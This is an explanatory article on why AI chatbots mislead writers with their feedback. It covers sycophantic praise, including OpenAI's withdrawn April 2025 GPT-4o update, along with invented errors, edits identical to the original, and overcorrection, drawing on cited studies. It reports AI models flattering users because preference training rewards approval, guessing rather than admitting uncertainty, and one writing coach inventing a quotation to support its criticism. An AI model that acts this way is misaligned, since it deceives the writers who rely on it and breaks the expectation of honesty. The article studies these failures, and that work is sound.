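However, Cheng and colleagues tested personal advice, not feedback on writing. Someone who asks about a quarrel may want to hear that the other person was at fault, while someone who submits a draft may want to improve it. Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, whereas preference training often compares two replies, and flattery may look worse beside precise criticism. The results also don't clearly support the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own requests. The gap in quality ratings was smallest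 when participants discussed their own conflicts, though that experiment differed from the others in several ways.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI changed the rewards used to train GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had released it over 24 and 25 April. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT had begun offering "uncritical praise for virtually any user idea". On the night of Sunday the 27th, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

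OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation, which it calls an early assessment. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and an additional reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and notes that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. People who click the buttons are rating answers to their own requests, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement produces the most bias.

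In its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Such feedback is a particular problem with writing. A novelist who is told that a chapter is superb can click thumbs-up within seconds, and that rating stays in the data. The novelist will find out whether the praise was deserved only when an agent or editor reads the chapter, perhaps months later.

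OpenAI did not catch the problem before the release. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy specifically. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong. A trial that measures what users like is poorly suited to finding sycophancy, which arises partly because users like sycophantic answers.

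This is the clearest public example of a change in rewards followed by a change in praise, but it is not a controlled experiment. OpenAI made several changes at once and does not report a test in which it removed only the thumbs-up reward. The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the withdrawal and found differences that could explain the flattery. OpenAI also discussed conversation in general, including replies that validated doubts or fuelled anger, and did not examine feedback on drafts.

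### What developers say they want

The withdrawn update conflicted with OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the document had "an entire section" on avoiding sycophancy. When OpenAI introduced the February 2025 version, it wrote that models should "give critical feedback when appropriate" and said that people had asked for this. Most of the guidelines are defaults that users can override, so a writer who wants only encouragement may ask for it. Anthropic has a similar standard, praise in proportion to merit, which is more explicit about what praise should depend on.

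Neither standard specifies how much criticism a nervous beginner should get on a first story. "When appropriate" leaves that to the model, and so to its training. OpenAI lists several things it considers when designing rewards, including whether answers are correct, whether they follow the Model Spec and whether users like them. For a weak draft, what users like may conflict with the other two, and the outcome then depends on how much weight each one has.

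Published standards are a poor guide to what a model will do. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow its Model Spec, which they call a "north star" towards which the company keeps adjusting its systems. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour, and gives the GPT-4o update as an example. OpenAI also revises the Model Spec regularly, and said in 2025 that it no longer announces every new version in a blog post.

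### Learning praise from human feedback

A model would probably praise writing even without preference training, because it learns from text by people who do. Many writing workshops ask participants to say what works in a piece before they say what doesn't. Teachers often place a criticism between two compliments to avoid discouraging the pupil. Readers who comment on an amateur story online are likely to be those who enjoyed it enough to finish. A model that has learned to predict such text will tend to begin a review with a compliment.

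A good teacher finds something that works in a draft and compliments it. The opening compliment and its vocabulary recur in thousands of examples, but the link between a compliment and a particular passage differs each time, so it is harder to learn. A model could therefore learn where to put praise without learning when the writing deserves it. GPT-5's reviews of a blogger's unfinished notes and finished post would fit this explanation, since both put praise around a little criticism.

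Supervised fine-tuning can strengthen the habit. OpenAI says that it fine-tunes its models on "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". If the existing models overpraise, the new model will learn to overpraise by imitation, even if preference training originally caused the problem. Preference training can then strengthen the habit in the new model, whose responses may be used to fine-tune the next one.

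This account rests mostly on inference. The nearest thing to evidence from writing feedback comes from Tan, Phalen and Demszky, who found extra praise for students labelled Black, similar to a pattern among human teachers. Imitation would explain the similarity, but so would preference training if the raters shared the teachers' habits.

The kind of praise that models give fits less well with the idea that they learned it from careful teachers, who might be expected to praise effort more. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that models mostly praised the user's answer itself, as in "it's a strong, nuanced answer", and much less often the work that went into it. But the models were replying to short answers and statements, and a reviewer of a finished text would naturally talk about the text.

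### Praise and agreement inside the model

The experiments by Shapira and Cheng and their colleagues measured agreement and affirmation. How far their results apply to praise depends partly on whether models produce all three in the same way. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) investigated this by examining models' internal states in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They used simple sums and factual claims, such as a user's belief that 18 − 12 is 5. They varied whether the user was right and whether the reply contained praise, such as "That was such an insightful question".

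An internal state is a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the states for replies that showed it and subtracted the average for replies that did not:

w = mean state with the behaviour − mean state without it

The result, w, is a direction in that space. The researchers compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for agreeing with a correct claim and agreeing with a false one were almost the same, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both throughout, with a cosine below 0.2.

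A model might have separate directions without using them separately, so the researchers also tried changing one behaviour at a time. While the model was producing a reply, they added a multiple of that behaviour's direction to its internal state. In Qwen3 30B, adding the praise direction changed the rate of praise by 9.3 percentage points on average across the layers, while the larger of the two changes in agreement averaged 0.4 points. The behaviours were less separate in a smaller Llama model, where the figures were 38.8 and 7.9 points. Adding the direction for agreement with false claims likewise had little effect on praise.

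The experiment shows that praise and agreement can vary independently, but it provides little evidence about whether praise is deserved. The researchers inserted the praise and counted all of it as sycophantic, whatever the user had written. The direction they found therefore separates replies with praise from replies without it, and does not distinguish earned praise from empty praise. The material was also far simpler than an essay, and the more realistic conversations they used as a check tested agreement rather than praise.

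Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about any general score for sycophancy. A developer could train a model to stop endorsing false claims without reducing its praise for bad poems. Many comparisons of newer models measure agreement, and improvement on those tests does not establish that feedback on writing has become more honest. However, behaviours with separate internal directions can have the same origin. Rewarding pleasing answers could strengthen both, and the GPT-4o update did increase flattery and validation at the same time.

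### Which explanation fits feedback on writing

The tests on essays and stories show how models praise writing but not which training stage causes it. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants were kinder to texts that the user claimed to like or to have written. Preference training would explain this, since raters may favour replies that please the user. But human readers are also gentler about a text when talking to its author, so a model that only imitated them would show the same difference.

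One model gave perfect scores to every AI-written story with no writer present, which looks less like an attempt to please anyone. The scores are consistent with imitation, but also with a habit that began in preference training and then spread to other situations. They could also mean that the model did not detect any difference in quality between the stories.

A direct test would ask the same model to review drafts of known quality before and after preference training. Imitation would be the likelier source of unwarranted praise if the model gave weak drafts glowing reviews before that training, and preference training would be the likelier source if such reviews became much more common afterwards. Shapira and colleagues made a similar comparison with factual questions and found that the version with preference training endorsed more of the users' mistakes. This makes preference training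 the better supported explanation, but applying it to drafts assumes that training affects praise as it affects agreement.

The same drafts could show whether the model can recognise weak writing. A tester would ask it to rank two drafts, as the blogger who tested GPT-5 suggested, and then to review each in a separate conversation. If the model ranks them correctly but calls both wonderful, it can identify the weaker draft but its reviews leave out what the writer needs to know.

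## Invented errors and suggested edits identical to the original

A model may tell a writer to correct "councill" in a paragraph that spells "council" correctly. Rewards for pleasing answers don't easily explain this, though they can explain why a model calls a dull story wonderful. Other explanations involve the wording of the request, the format of the reply, the way models represent text, and damage to the text before it reaches the model. Researchers have tested only some of these, and rarely on proofreading.

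### Misreporting the difference between two sentences

In *GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models*, Song, Krishna and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 pairs of German sentences, one written by a learner and the other a corrected version, and asked it to explain each correction. GPT-4 only had to see how the two sentences differed, not find the errors itself.

The researchers used 30 pairs, five from each of six levels of proficiency. GPT-4 named 120 edits where annotators had found 90. Its precision was 0.675 and its recall 0.602, so about a third of the edits it named were wrong and it missed about two fifths of the real ones. (These figures don't quite fit together. If 67.5% of the 120 edits were right, that makes 81, which is 90% of the annotators' 90 edits and not 60%. Either the researchers counted edits in more than one way or one of the figures is wrong.)

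In one pair, the learner wrote "Bitte antworten sreiben Sie?" and the corrected version was "Bitte antworten und schreiben Sie", roughly "Please answer and write". GPT-4 correctly explained the misspelling of "schreiben". It also reported that "Sie" had moved, although "Sie" is the last word of both sentences.

When Song and colleagues included a list of the true edits in the request, GPT-4's precision rose to 0.862 and its recall to 0.824. Many of its earlier errors had therefore come from finding the differences rather than explaining them. Even with the list, GPT-4 got about one in seven of its edits wrong.

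The researchers then split the work into two steps. A language model first listed the separate edits in each pair, aided by a rough comparison from ordinary software, and GPT-4 then explained each edit. Two German teachers checked 1,986 explanations and judged 93.9% fully correct. Only 15 described an error that did not exist, and 12 of those came from a faulty list of edits. The 15 include overcorrections, in which a correct word was reported as wrong, as well as invented errors, in which the word appeared in neither sentence. A teacher who checked 302 explanations of Chinese corrections found none that described a nonexistent error.

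GPT-4 is now an old model, and the first trial and the full system used different sentences and different scoring. Still, the results suggest that a model is much less likely to invent errors when it has a reliable list of what to explain, which someone who pastes a draft into a chatbot doesn't have.

### Requests that assume an error

One pair in the German material accidentally contained the same sentence twice. The prompt asked GPT-4 to explain the corrections, which implied that there were some. Although the list of edits was empty, GPT-4 described an error in the first sentence that the second had supposedly corrected.

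This is a single case, but Yang's experiment on the wording of requests had no comparable one, because every passage in it contained errors.

The question "What are the mistakes in this paragraph?" also assumes that there are mistakes. If the writer of the library paragraph has already corrected "recieved" and no mistakes remain, an AI that accepts the assumption might invent one. For example, it might advise changing "neigbour" to "neighbour" when the draft already has "neighbour".

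When given very little text to correct, a model can write about the request instead. *Exploring the Feasibility of Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction with a Single LLM* (2025) compared 17 fairly small models at correcting grammar. One of the texts was just a name, "Helen Ryan". As its correction, a model called Tower returned a short account of how Helen Ryan "edited the following text for spelling and grammar errors". It seems to have made up this story using words from its instructions.

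### When a guess pays better than silence

A model could always answer that it found no errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a general explanation of why models tend to say something definite instead. The paper covers hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, including ones that contradict the user's prompt. An invented error is a statement of this kind.

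They argue that the way developers score models rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Students bluff in exams for the same reason. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong, and one gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty. If developers train models to do well on such tests, the models may learn to guess.

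Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. They choose a confidence level t and set the penalty at t/(1 − t). The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table applies this to a reviewer deciding whether to report a suspected error.

| Chance that the report is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
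|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.20 | −0.60 | −7.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.50 |

A proofreading test that counts only how many real errors a model fixes, as Revise's headline figure does, has no penalty for false reports, so a model gains by reporting every suspicion, however faint. With a penalty of 9 for a false report, a model gains only by reporting errors that are very likely to be real.

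This argument applies less directly to proofreading, because "I found no errors" is the correct answer for a clean text, whereas "I don't know" is never the correct answer to a factual question. A test with enough clean texts would reward a model for reporting no errors, even if it only marked answers right or wrong. The argument is therefore strongest where every text in training or testing contains an error. None of the ten tests was about proofreading, and the researchers didn't check whether different scoring leads to fewer invented errors, so this explanation of false corrections is well argued but untested.

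### Filling in the list

The list format may also lead a chatbot to keep reporting errors after it has run out of real ones. ChatGPT gave the writer of the blog ANIAT a list of 14 supposed mistakes. Only four led the blogger to something that needed fixing, and two of those quoted the same garbled string of letters. In seven others, including the supposed comma splice and the supposed wrong number, ChatGPT conceded that the text was acceptable, using phrases such as "Grammatically fine" and "not an error". In two more, it called the suggested change optional.

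ChatGPT began each item with a heading that named a fault, then quoted the sentence and assessed it. Because it writes one token at a time, it couldn't go back and delete the heading when it then wrote that the sentence was fine.

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, saw something similar when the explanation was supposed to come first. They asked six models to mark errors in short texts, such as weather forecasts and football reports, by comparing them with the underlying data. For each error, the model had to give an explanation, the words concerned and a category. Occasionally a model, usually GPT-4o, marked correct words as errors and then explained that they were correct, for example that the description of a game's duration "aligns with the data".

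The researchers used software that allowed only complete, valid forms. A model could return an empty list, but once it started an item it had to supply all three parts, even if it had just explained that the words contained no error. This would explain what the researchers saw, though they did not test it.

They did find that Llama 3.3 marked fewer passages when told to write out its reasoning first, 0.8 per text instead of 2.4. But its agreement with their own annotations also fell, from 0.20 to 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect, because it tended to drop errors if it could find some argument against them. Reasoning mostly made this model more reluctant to criticise. The same instruction hardly changed the results for DeepSeek-R1, which already reasons before it answers.

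### Letters and line numbers

A model receives text as tokens, and a short word such as "council" may be a single token. A person checking the spelling can look at each letter, but the model has to have learned which letters the token stands for.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem by asking models how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is 1, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's assistant did no better, with some answers as high as 7. The models receive the word in pieces such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and reached the right number, so a model can overcome the difficulty.

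An AI reviewer could invent a misspelling in the same way, by associating the token for "council" with the wrong letters and reporting a double l. This is conjecture, since the experiment was about counting. It probably doesn't explain most invented errors in ordinary words, because models rarely misspell those words in their own writing. Such mistakes are more plausible with names, codes and other unusual strings. One sentence in ANIAT's post contained two four-letter codes, both with their middle letters swapped, and ChatGPT noticed only one.

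Models can also give the wrong location for an error. In ANIAT's *LLM proofreading update* (2025), the blogger asked ChatGPT and Claude for the line number of each error, and both returned numbers that made no sense. They gave the right numbers only after the blogger repeated the instruction and had them redo the analysis. The blogger then began putting a number at the start of each line before pasting the text, and both models answered correctly because they could copy the numbers instead of counting lines.

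A wrong line number can make a real error look invented. If the feedback cites line 12 but the mistake is in line 15, the writer may find nothing wrong and dismiss the report. Counting errors as invented based on location alone would therefore overstate how many there are. According to ANIAT, the two chatbots reported both real and "hallucinatory" errors, but the number of false reports was acceptably small.

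### Damage before the model reads the text

Sometimes the reported error is in the text the model received but not in the text the writer sent. Many writers upload a PDF or a word-processor file, and software first extracts the words from it. Extraction can split words that were hyphenated at the end of a line, run footnote numbers into the words before them, or mix up the lines of two columns.

Typesetting programs often print a double f as a single joined character. If the writer of the library paragraph uploads it as a PDF, the extraction software may not recognise this character and may leave it out, so that the model receives "a ord" instead of "afford". The model then correctly reports a misspelling in the text it received, but the writer opens the file, sees "afford" and concludes that the model made the error up.

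Models report this debris as a fault in the writing. Kasner and colleagues found that some of the false errors in their study were stray formatting codes and off-topic material left in the text. Parsing faults also occurred in an experiment on Wikipedia articles. More detailed instructions might help with formatting codes, but they can't restore letters that the software has lost. A writer can check for damage by copying the text from the uploaded file into a plain-text editor, although the chatbot's software may extract it differently. Pasting the text into the chat avoids the conversion.

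### Quotations that are not in the text

*Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) explains that generative models have no explicit way to refer to a particular part of their input, as a human proofreader does by marking a phrase on the page. They can give its position as a number, copy out the whole text with tags around the relevant words, or quote the words. A model generates a quotation as it does the rest of its reply, so having the original text in its input makes an accurate quotation likely but doesn't guarantee it.

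Semin and colleagues tested a method that guarantees exact quotations. At each step, it allows only tokens that continue some passage of the input, so the model can't quote words that aren't there. This removed mismatches between the quotations and the input without making the models worse at labelling passages. The model could still label a correct passage as an error.

When given a long document, an unrestricted model can quote a passage that does not exist. In *Creative Writing Coach Hallucinating Badly*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a novelist describes using the company's writing coach, a version of ChatGPT set up to give feedback on fiction. The coach offered to make the novel's dialogue more natural and quoted a character named Labra as saying, "Mother, I am perplexed by the events that transpired in the forest today." It criticised the line as too formal and supplied a more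 relaxed version. The novelist searched the file for the line and did not find it. The scene was not in the novel either.

The invented dialogue is a textbook example of the stilted speech that the coach criticized. The novelist says the coach produced such passages when asked for examples to support its feedback. This suggests that the coach made the criticism first and then invented a quotation to fit it. A general remark about dialogue could apply to thousands of novels, and the coach had no line from this one to cite when asked for evidence.

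The coach may not have received the relevant pages. Software that handles very long files sometimes passes the model only selected extracts, and a model asked about the rest mostly has to guess. When the novelist tried a second novel, the coach gave line numbers and accurate criticism. Two books are too few to show whether length, file format or something else made the difference.

Programming assistants misquote on a larger scale, though their errors are usually much smaller. Many of them change a file by submitting two strings, the existing code and its replacement, and the edit fails unless the first string exactly matches text in the file. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) examined 4,000 attempts by such assistants to fix real software problems. Failures to find the quoted string were prominent among the unsuccessful attempts, typically because of formatting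 or small differences in the text. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) likewise names mismatched spaces and formatting as a typical cause of failed edits.

These assistants at least get an error message when they misquote, but a chatbot proofreading an essay in conversation usually doesn't, so the writer has to find the mismatch.

### How a correction comes to match the original

A small misquotation can also lead an AI to suggest replacing a phrase with itself, as in "Change 'closed in March' to 'closed in March'". Such a suggestion can arise in at least three ways, and in two of them the draft may contain something that needs changing.

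#### A replacement with nothing to replace

A model may start writing a correction before it has found an error. Once it has written "Change 'closed in March' to", it needs a replacement phrase. Because the original phrase is already correct, repeating it is the best way to finish a sentence that the model should not have started.

Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly. GPT-4's comments on some German corrections show that a model will fill in a template even when it has nothing to put in it. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4 a template like "The word X is inserted because", and in 31 explanations it wrote that the word '' had been inserted or deleted, with nothing between the quotation marks. The corrections themselves were real, however, so these are not cases of an edit identical to the original.

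#### A repair made while quoting

The model may also correct a mistake while quoting it. The library paragraph contains "recieved". The word is usually spelled "received" in the model's training text, so the model is likely to write the correct spelling even inside a quotation. The writer then reads "Change 'received' to 'received'", takes it for nonsense and leaves the misspelling in place, even though the model had found a real error.

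Models sometimes correct wording that they are supposed to leave unchanged. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) used Llama 3 70B to remove surplus spaces from sentences that human annotators had already corrected. The model made other changes in fewer than 10% of the examples. An initial look suggested that most of these changes fixed errors the annotators had missed.

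A log on the support forum of Discourse, a discussion software company, shows a model altering a user's text while presenting it as the original. The thread, *Proofread text inserts the text twice*, is about a fault in a proofreading tool. The tool instructed the model, a version of Qwen 2.5, to return the corrected text, or the unchanged text if nothing needed fixing. The model instead returned both a copy of the user's text and a corrected version. The user had written "new commits are added every day", but the copy and the correction both used "daily" instead of "every day".

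Anyone comparing the copy with the correction would have found no difference and concluded that the model had left the sentence alone. But "every day" was not a mistake, so this log does not show a hidden error. The log and the Llama result together make silent repair the best supported explanation for identical edits, although neither source shows a real mistake followed by both a corrected quotation and a matching replacement.

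#### A difference that the reader cannot see

Finally, the original and the suggested edit may differ in a way that is hard to see. A no-break space, which keeps two words on the same line, looks like an ordinary space. A hyphen and a short dash are hard to tell apart in some typefaces, and so are straight and curly apostrophes. Web pages normally show two spaces in a row as one, so a correct suggestion to delete an extra space can appear as two identical phrases.

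ANIAT's list contains a possible example. ChatGPT advised the blogger to write dashes consistently as "either — or —", but both alternatives appear on the published page as the same long dash. The blogger says that Markdown, the formatting system used for the post, also accepts two hyphens in place of a long dash. ChatGPT may have written two hyphens for one of the alternatives, and software may have converted them to a dash, but nothing on the page confirms this. The advice was unnecessary either way, since the blogger had used the same dash throughout.

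### How often identical edits occur

The evidence on proofreading is limited to isolated reports and indirect signs, so there is no reliable estimate of how often these errors occur. When Song and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 2 and other models list the differences between sentences, some of the listed edits replaced words with the same words. The researchers wrote a simple rule to delete these edits, along with other basic mistakes, and scored the rest. Their use of a rule suggests that the problem was familiar, but they do not say how many edits it removed.

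Revise's proofreading test would not show how often models suggest edits identical to the original either. If a model replaces a misspelled word with the same misspelling, the test has to count that as a missed error or a bad fix, together with other failures. If the model replaces a correct phrase with itself, the text doesn't change and neither count is affected.

Researchers have counted identical edits more systematically in code. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* examines 4,000 attempts by two programming assistants, each run with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers read 15% of the attempts by hand and listed wasteful patterns. One was an edit that has no effect because the old and new strings are the same. They then searched all the attempts for each pattern automatically.

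Editing problems as a group were rarer in attempts that solved the software problem, and weaker models had more of them than Claude Sonnet 4. But the group also included edits that targeted a string missing from the file or occurring more than once, repeated failures and reversed edits, so the pattern does not show how edits without effect vary on their own. Code also differs from prose in ways that could matter. For example, an assistant that rewrites a long block of code has many more characters to reproduce than one that suggests a comma.

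### Telling identical edits apart

When a model's suggested replacement is identical to the words it quoted, the writer can usually tell what kind of suggestion it is by comparing both with the draft.

1. Copy the quoted words from the reply and search for them in the draft. If they are not there, search for the words around them to find the passage that the model probably meant.
2. Compare the quoted words with the replacement character by character, using a text-comparison tool. Looking at them is not enough.
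3. If the tool reports a difference that isn't visible, apply Unicode normalisation to both sides and compare them again.

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, can encode some characters in more than one way. For example, é can be a single character or an e followed by a separate accent. Normalisation converts such variants to a common form. The usual form, NFC, handles accents. A stronger form, NFKC, also turns a no-break space into an ordinary space and a joined double f into two letters. Neither form converts curly quotation marks to straight ones, dashes to hyphens, or two spaces to one, so the writer has to check for those differences separately.

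The table shows how the steps sort five suggestions about the library paragraph. The last is an ordinary invented error, for comparison.

| Suggestion | Search in the draft | Comparison of the two sides | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "closed in March" → "closed in March" | Found | Same characters | Empty edit: nothing to change |
| "received" → "received" | Not found; the draft has "recieved" | Same characters | Silent repair: the draft contains a real error |
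| "Mill Street" → "Mill Street", with a no-break space in the replacement | Found | Different, but the same after NFKC | Invisible change, which the writer may or may not want |
| "afford" → "afford", with a joined double f in the quoted words | Not found; the draft has two separate letters | Different, but the same after NFKC | Probable damage from file conversion |
| "councill" → "council" | Not found; the draft has "council" | Different even after NFKC | Invented error |

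The search should be exact. Some word processors treat straight and curly quotation marks as the same when searching, which would hide the difference, so a plain-text editor is safer. For an uploaded file, it also helps to search the extracted text if the software provides it. Finding "a ord" there would show that the conversion caused the error that the AI seemed to have invented.

A search for a short quotation can match the wrong passage. If the library paragraph were part of a longer article that spelled "received" correctly elsewhere, the search would find that spelling, and the silent repair would look like an empty edit. Programming assistants have a similar problem when the code they quote occurs several times in a file, which *CODESTRUCT* lists as another typical reason for failed edits. Checking every occurrence of the word, or asking the model for the whole sentence, solves the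 problem.

A proofreading tool could run the same checks automatically before showing its suggestions. Deleting every suggestion whose quoted text and correction match, as Song and colleagues did, would be simpler, but in a proofreader it would also discard the report about "recieved".

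## Correct writing marked as wrong

A writer can find invented errors by searching the draft, and identical edits by comparing the original wording with the suggested wording, but neither check reveals overcorrections. If an AI reviewer tells the writer of the library paragraph to delete the comma after "newspapers", the suggestion passes both checks, because the comma is in the draft and deleting it would change the text. To judge the suggestion, the writer has to know whether the comma was wrong.

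An AI reviewer may misapply a grammar rule, present a matter of taste as an error, or rewrite a passage that needed only a small fix. A grammar book can settle a dispute about a rule, but not about taste. Whether the rewrite is a fault depends on what the writer asked for.

### Rules, taste and rewrites

English normally has no comma before a clause that identifies which thing the writer means, as in "the newspapers that she could not afford". Deleting the comma misapplies this rule, because the clause in the library paragraph only adds a fact. Correct sentences can also look as if they break a rule. "It is important that he go" is standard in formal American English, although "he go" would usually be wrong. *M-GATE* tests models on this construction, among other difficult points of grammar.

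Feedback on matters of taste is harder to dispute. In *Claude revision report, May 2025*, the fiction writer Robin Sloan (2025) describes having Claude plan and carry out revisions to a very short story. Claude proposed replacing the opening line, "Another idiot with a trillion souls in his back pocket", with one that explained more of the situation. It also cut the word "weirdo" from a description of a researcher and called the new sentence "more precise, more chilling". Sloan rejected every edit. He thought they made the story duller and more conventional, but found it difficult to explain exactly why they were bad.

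Sloan had asked for revisions, so these suggestions were not spurious corrections. But models also present preferences as corrections when they proofread. *CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on professional writing in Chinese and found that they often replaced acceptable wording with wording they called "more formal" or "more standard". "More formal" is clearly a preference, but "more standard" sounds like a rule. A writer who gets such a comment can ask which rule the original broke.

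A rewrite can combine a real correction with several needless changes. Asked to fix the spelling in "Nobody who wrote to complain has recieved an answer", a model might return "No complainants have received a response". This corrects the misspelling but also replaces most of the writer's other words. The writer may not notice the extra changes if the model returns a whole corrected text instead of a list of changes.

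### What human proofreaders left alone

*Comparing human and LLM proofreading in L2 writing* shows how far models go beyond what a human proofreader would change. The study used 656 argumentative essays by 328 college students learning English in ten parts of Asia, which professional proofreaders had already edited. The researchers had GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, proofread the unedited originals, then compared the vocabulary and sentence structure of all the versions.

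Both the proofreaders and the models made neighbouring words go together more naturally. But the proofreaders hardly changed the number of different words in an essay (an estimated rise of 0.63), while the models raised it by 17 to 20. All three models also used rarer and less concrete words, attached more adjectives to nouns and used "be" less often as a main verb. The proofreaders made no significant change to any of these. The models' versions also narrowed the differences in vocabulary between weaker and stronger students, so a teacher would learn less from those versions about what each student can do.

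In one essay, a student wrote "become the social problem". Changing "the" to "a" would have been enough, but the edited version was "become a significant social problem", which is a stronger claim. Another student's "I often can smell" became "I often catch a whiff", which the researchers say changed the intended meaning.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the proofreaders had instructions not to add content or change the organisation of the essays, and the prompt for the models left this out. Such instructions may not be enough to prevent the problem, though. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that even with minimal edits, models increased the use of adjectives by 40% to 87% and reduced pronouns by 31% to 56%. Correcting errors would rarely require so many new adjectives.

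### Weighing false edits against missed errors

Researchers who study grammatical error correction usually compare a model's edits with those of a human annotator. They then combine precision P and recall R in a single score:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally. The field's usual choice is β = 0.5, which favours precision:

F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

The choice can reverse a ranking. The table compares two imaginary editors working on a text with 100 true errors.

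| | Editor A | Editor B |
|---|---|---|
| Edits made | 160 | 50 |
| Right | 80 | 45 |
| False | 80 | 5 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 55 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| F0.5 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

Editor A is slightly ahead on F1, but Editor B is well ahead on F0.5. Rewriting the formula with counts shows why:

F0.5 = right / (right + 0.8 × false + 0.2 × missed)

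A false edit counts four times as much as a missed error. This ratio is a convention and won't suit everyone. A novelist who has to consider every suggestion may prefer Editor B, while someone about to print a thousand leaflets may accept 80 false edits if it means missing 20 errors instead of 55.

### False edits in grammar tests

Chatbots have tended to resemble Editor A, while smaller models trained specifically to correct grammar resemble Editor B. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (Park, Do and Lee, 2025) collects results on BEA-19, a standard English test. GPT-3.5, given one worked example, had a precision of 34.6% and a recall of 69.7%. EditScorer, a specialised system, had a precision of 81.0% and a recall of 56.1%. The F0.5 scores were 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.74 for EditScorer.

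The difference comes largely from training. Training Llama 2 13B on grammar correction raised its precision from 30.6% to 59.8% on a development set from the same test, while its recall barely moved, from 45.0% to 46.1%. For every 100 real errors, that works out to about 102 false edits before training and 31 after. On another test, precision rose from 49.1% to 77.3%, but recall fell from 56.1% to 45.6%.

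The wording of a request also affects how often a chatbot marks correct writing as wrong. Park and colleagues started with a prompt that told GPT-3.5 to keep the sentence structure unchanged as far as possible, then replaced that instruction with "find as many errors as you can". Recall rose from 51.7% to 54.8%, and precision fell from 52.8% to 48.2%. Per 100 real errors, GPT-3.5 fixed about three more and made about 13 more false edits. Asking a chatbot to be thorough may likewise add more false corrections than real ones.

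Asking another chatbot to remove the unnecessary corrections did not help. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo the original sentence, an overcorrected version and a more cautious one, with the differences marked, and told them to avoid unnecessary changes. Recall rose again, but precision fell. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) proposes a different approach, which is to have one model correct a sentence several times and keep the edits that most versions share.

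More recent work has found many false edits by newer open models. In *Encode Errors*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) report that Llama 3.1 8B, given randomly chosen worked examples, made 1,529 right edits and 1,315 false ones on an English test. In Romanian, false edits outnumbered right ones by 1,752 to 970. On the English test, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 corrected more of the errors than the 7-billion version (recall of 58.0% against 53.5%), but a smaller share of its edits were right (precision of 49.2% against 54.4%). The counts of false edits overstate how often the models changed correct text, because they can include wrong repairs of real errors.

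Peng and colleagues also examined Llama's internal states while it corrected text. One direction in those states largely separated words that needed correcting from words that did not. Edits with a strong signal in that direction were more likely to be right, while false edits often had a weak signal. This suggests that overcorrection comes partly from editing on little evidence, and not only from failing to tell correct words from incorrect ones.

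False edits are much more common in some kinds of correction than in others. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) gives a "false insertion rate" for each kind. From the published figures, this rate appears to be the share of a model's edits of that kind that did not match the reference answer.

| Kind of edit | GPT-4o | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
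| Correcting a spelling | 6.7% | 6.0% | 11.1% |
| Adding a word such as "a" or "the" | 19.5% | 19.0% | 26.5% |
| Removing punctuation | 41.2% | 42.2% | 70.8% |
| Adding an adjective | 52.9% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

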